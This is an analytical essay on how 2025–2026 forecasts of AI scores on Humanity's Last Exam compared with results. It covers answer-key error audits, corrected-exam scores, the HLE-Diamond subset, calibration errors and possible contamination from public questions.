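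A simple extrapolation would have done about as well as the crowd. Projecting forward at the pace of progress on the MATH test would have given about 40 per cent from the leaderboard's April score and about 58 from OpenAI's February score. The results were 37.5 and 50.0, so both projections were slightly too high. The developers' view that a model could plausibly pass 50 per cent in 2025 was nearly right if tools count, since the best score with tools reached 50 per cent but did not pass it. Scores in December were still far from Downing's saturation.

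### Whether forecasters usually expected too much

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people had forecast AI's progress in 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey's five benchmarks did not include HLE, but the forecasts are a useful comparison because they cover the same year.

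On the FrontierMath problems, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research tasks, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts for the other three benchmarks were further off. Forecasters expected 60 per cent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the best model reached 72.6. They expected 62 on Cybench, which uses problems from cybersecurity competitions, and the result was 82. The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, where it was 88 and the result was 80.9.

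If scores with tools count, the final HLE forecast would be among the most accurate of these. If the leaderboard score is used, its error would be 12.6 points, the same size as the OSWorld error but in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's explanation of the SWE-bench miss may also apply to HLE. Some SWE-bench forecasters argued that scores climb quickly once a test enters the steep middle part of its curve, so they placed their estimates near the top. Others started from an outdated best score of 55 per cent, when OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7. The HLE forecasters faced similar uncertainty about which score to start from.

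Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, was more critical of forecasters in general. Over 18 months, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, as did Todd, whose own forecasts date from March 2025, the month the HLE question opened. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated progress, and only slightly.

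The HLE question does not fit that pattern well. Under all three readings, no recorded median was more than a point too low, and under two of them every median was well above the result. This may be partly because of who was forecasting. People who seek out a question about an AI exam probably follow the field closely, as the AI Digest respondents did, and Epoch AI found that group mostly accurate on benchmarks. The same group was much less accurate about AI's commercial growth. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

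The period also matters, because Todd's review runs to October 2026 and the HLE question covered only 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted in *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast progress. By July their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75 per cent, so their forecast was still too fast, but less so than it had seemed at the end of 2025.

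## The corrected exam and the scores of 2026

All three possible results for 2025 depend on the exam's answer keys being correct. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, had already cast doubt on those keys in July 2025 with an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

### Errors in the answer keys

FutureHouse used AI analysis and human reviewers to check HLE's chemistry and biology answers against the published literature. About 29 per cent were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

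In reply, Phan and colleagues reported a review that only partly confirmed the audit. Experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4 per cent of the public set and on about 18 per cent of the questions in biology, chemistry and health, though experts who disagree with the key can also be mistaken. With a single reviewer, the rate was 25 per cent, much closer to FutureHouse's figure, so the two teams may have disagreed more about how many people should check each question than about the questions themselves. In October 2025 Phan and colleagues launched HLE-Rolling, a version that they update with corrections and new questions. The updates improve the exam but make it poorly suited to long forecasts, because the questions can change before a forecast resolves.

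*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided what to do with each question. They accepted 668 unchanged. For those that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, often because checking them would take rarer expertise or because specialists disagreed.

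One faulty question concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small "draft" model proposes each word and a larger one accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to work out how often the larger model would accept if the same model played both roles. The correct answer is always, because the probability of accepting a word is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, capped at 1, and for identical models that ratio is exactly 1. The answer key gave less than always, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles, so a model that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong.

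Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect grading. Zhai and colleagues therefore also reported scores on just the questions where they had changed the wording or the answer. All the figures below are for text-only questions, averaged over five attempts.

| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, corrected (%) | Changed questions, original (%) | Changed questions, corrected (%) |
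|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The corrections raised every model's score but did not change their ranking. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the team used models' answers as evidence to find and correct errors. This could have biased the new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

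### The highest score a perfect model could get

FutureHouse's figure alone implies a modest loss. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18 per cent of the exam, so if 30 per cent of their keys were wrong, a perfect answerer would lose

0.30 × 18 = 5.4 points,

and score about 95 per cent. This assumes that every other subject is free of errors, which is clearly untrue. Among the questions that failed Alibaba's first check, 37 per cent of the mathematics answers were wrong, about the same as the 38 per cent in biology and medicine, and mathematics is by far the largest subject. If the organisers' own 15.4 per cent is the true error rate, the ceiling is about 85 per cent.

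Alibaba's scores allow a separate estimate of the ceiling. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole text-only exam and 29.9 on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26 per cent of the exam. Some of them were answerable in their original form, since Gemini scored 19.0 per cent on them, which is 39 per cent of its score on the corrected versions. If the other 61 per cent were unanswerable, they made up about 16 per cent of the exam. The same calculation gives 16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19 per cent for GPT-5.2. The ceiling is therefore between 81 and 84 per cent, close to the figure from the organisers' review.

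Faulty answer keys make a score above 90 per cent very hard to reach, and perhaps impossible. If they cap the score at 95 per cent, a model would need to answer about 95 per cent of the sound questions correctly to score 90. If they cap it at 85, a model could not reach 90 through correct answers alone, and a score that high would suggest it had learned the faulty keys. Downing's forecast of saturation and Manifold's markets on 85 and 95 per cent were therefore, in effect, partly bets on the quality of the answer keys. The errors matter less for forecasts near 50 per cent. With 15.4 per cent of the keys wrong, a model has to answer about 59 per cent of the sound questions correctly to score 50.

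### Scores on the original exam

Gemini 3 Pro had the top score on CAIS's dashboard in early February 2026, at 38.3 per cent. This was probably a text-only result, because Good Judgment Open directs its forecasters to the dashboard's index of text capabilities for the score. The higher scores came in spring and summer.

| Date (2026) | System | Score (%) | Questions | Tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
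| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7 | Full | Yes | Anthropic, listed by Zoom AI |
| 1 May | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4 | Full | No | Scale AI |
| 1 May | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | Full | No | Scale AI |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 64.5 | Full | Yes | Anthropic, listed by Zoom AI |
| August | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5 | Text-only | Apparently not | Artificial Analysis |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 54.9 | Text-only | Apparently not | Artificial Analysis |

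On Scale AI's leaderboard, the best score without tools had risen by nine points since November. The record with tools rose faster, from 50.0 per cent in December to 64.7 in April. The odds of a correct answer thus rose from 1 to 1.8 in four months, compared with 1.6 at the pace of the old MATH test. Anthropic's next release scored about the same. If the ceiling is 85 per cent, a score of 64.7 means answering about 76 per cent of the sound questions correctly.

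The scores with tools come from Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Zoom AI warns that copies of the exam online may inflate the score of any agent that does not filter them out. It marks the systems whose developers mention some filtering, including both of Anthropic's entries.

The August scores are from the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The company uses the 2,158 questions without images and gives each model one attempt. Fable 5's result is technically for two models, because the test set-up included the older Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

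### HLE-Diamond

On 22 September 2026, CAIS and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 HLE questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. HLE-Diamond now makes up a tenth of Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability. Artificial Analysis lists the original exam as a "legacy" test, along with MATH-500 and other tests that have become too easy for leading models.

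| Model | Developer | HLE-Diamond score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 80.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 72.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 71.3 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 44.9 |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 43.7 |

With 1,000 questions, a score of 80 has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Fable 5.2's lead is therefore real, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are practically tied.

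These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Fable 5.2 scored 25 points above Fable 5's 55.5 per cent on the original text questions, but both the model and the exam changed between the two results. Even if the 1,000 questions kept their original wording and answers, Fable 5.2's 802 correct answers could correspond to anything from 32 per cent on the original exam, if it failed all of the other 1,500 questions, to 92 per cent, if it got them all right. Both extremes are implausible, but the Diamond score alone doesn't show where between them the model belongs. The omitted questions presumably include many of the faulty ones, on which even a perfect model would lose marks. Diamond also gives reasoning and knowledge equal weight, which the original exam, with its heavy emphasis on mathematics, may not have done.

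A score on HLE-Diamond doesn't confirm a 2025 forecast that models would reach 80 per cent on HLE in 2026. The new subset does give models more room to improve, since fewer faulty answer keys would raise the highest score they could reach.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, opened a question on 6 February about the highest HLE score on CAIS's dashboard as of 18 December 2026. A day later, its users gave a 34 per cent chance to a score between 50 and 55, 45 per cent to one between 55 and 65, 21 per cent to one between 65 and 75, and none to any score outside that range. That puts the median at about 59, some 20 points above the dashboard's top score at the time. Very few people had probably made forecasts by then, because all seven bands had exactly equal shares the day before.

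The question resolves from a single source at a set time of day, which avoids most of the ambiguity of the Metaculus question. It is still open. Fable 5's August score of 55.5 per cent would fall in the most popular band. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, but the result depends on which models CAIS has tested by the time the question resolves.

Kalshi, an American exchange for real-money bets on events, has a contract that pays out if any language model reaches 60 per cent on the exam before 31 December. Octagon AI, which analyses such markets, reported a price that implied a chance of about 87 per cent, though only 350 contracts had been traded. The rules name the exam's own website as the source. An Anthropic model passed 60 per cent in April with tools, but the best independent score in August was 55.5 per cent. The contract may therefore raise the same problem of whose scores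 count as the 2025 question did.

### What a high score shows

Scale AI states that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions about cutting-edge science, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research on its own or has "artificial general intelligence". The caveat is plainly right, but "expert-level" needs a comparison with experts, and Phan and colleagues give no human score for the exam. On GPQA Diamond, an older set of science questions, people with doctorates score 65 per cent and skilled non-experts with web access score 34 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis. Without similar figures for HLE, Hendrycks's idea that a model above 50 per cent would match people was only a guess.

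One can argue that the models passed any single expert long ago, simply because the exam covers more than a hundred subjects. Imagine a mathematician of extraordinary range who solves half of all the mathematics questions and guesses 5 per cent of the rest correctly. The mathematician's score is

0.41 × 50 + 0.59 × 5 = 23.5,

less than GPT-5 scored without tools in 2025. A specialist in a subject that makes up 1 per cent of the exam would do far worse, with about 6 per cent even after answering nine in ten questions on that subject. So the argument from breadth is correct as far as individuals are concerned. But people usually consult an expert about that expert's own field, and every question in the exam came from someone who had worked out an answer to it. A hundred specialists who each took only the questions in their own field would be a much harder standard, and probably still a higher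 one than the models' scores on the original exam.

A high score could also partly reflect training on the public questions. Alibaba's figures are weak evidence of this. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the original versions of the changed questions, but higher than both on the corrected versions. A model that had seen the published answer keys would do relatively well on the originals. There are also innocent explanations. For example, some of the edits may have only fixed notation, and the models may have coped with the bad notation differently. Scores on the private questions would be much better evidence, but as of August 2025 Scale AI was not publishing any.

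Overconfidence is still a serious weakness. In May 2026 the four best models on Scale AI's leaderboard had calibration errors between 38 and 51 points. The top one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 46 per cent of the time and had an error of 51, the same as if it had stated 97 per cent confidence in every answer. Mistakes in the exam's answer key account for some of the error, because a model that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident when the key is wrong. With Alibaba's corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points, which is still a problem for anyone who wants to know which of its answers to trust.

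Success on difficult questions does not guarantee success on easy ones. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of 544 simple prompts, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the strictest measure counts a family as solved only if the model gets every variant right every time. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on one attempt, and they were right at least once for every family. They averaged only 85.8 per cent on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4 per cent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks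 AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

Across all 18 models tested, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for HLE's text questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five existing models had failed at least once, so the test overstates how often models fail on simple tasks in general. HLE's filter lowered its first scores in a similar way. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly is more relevant to HLE, because its scores usually rest on a single attempt per question.

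Research results show much more about a model's ability to do original work than a few extra points on HLE would. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress, formally verified by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Ordinary office work has to be tested separately, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six, including HLE-Diamond leaders Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.
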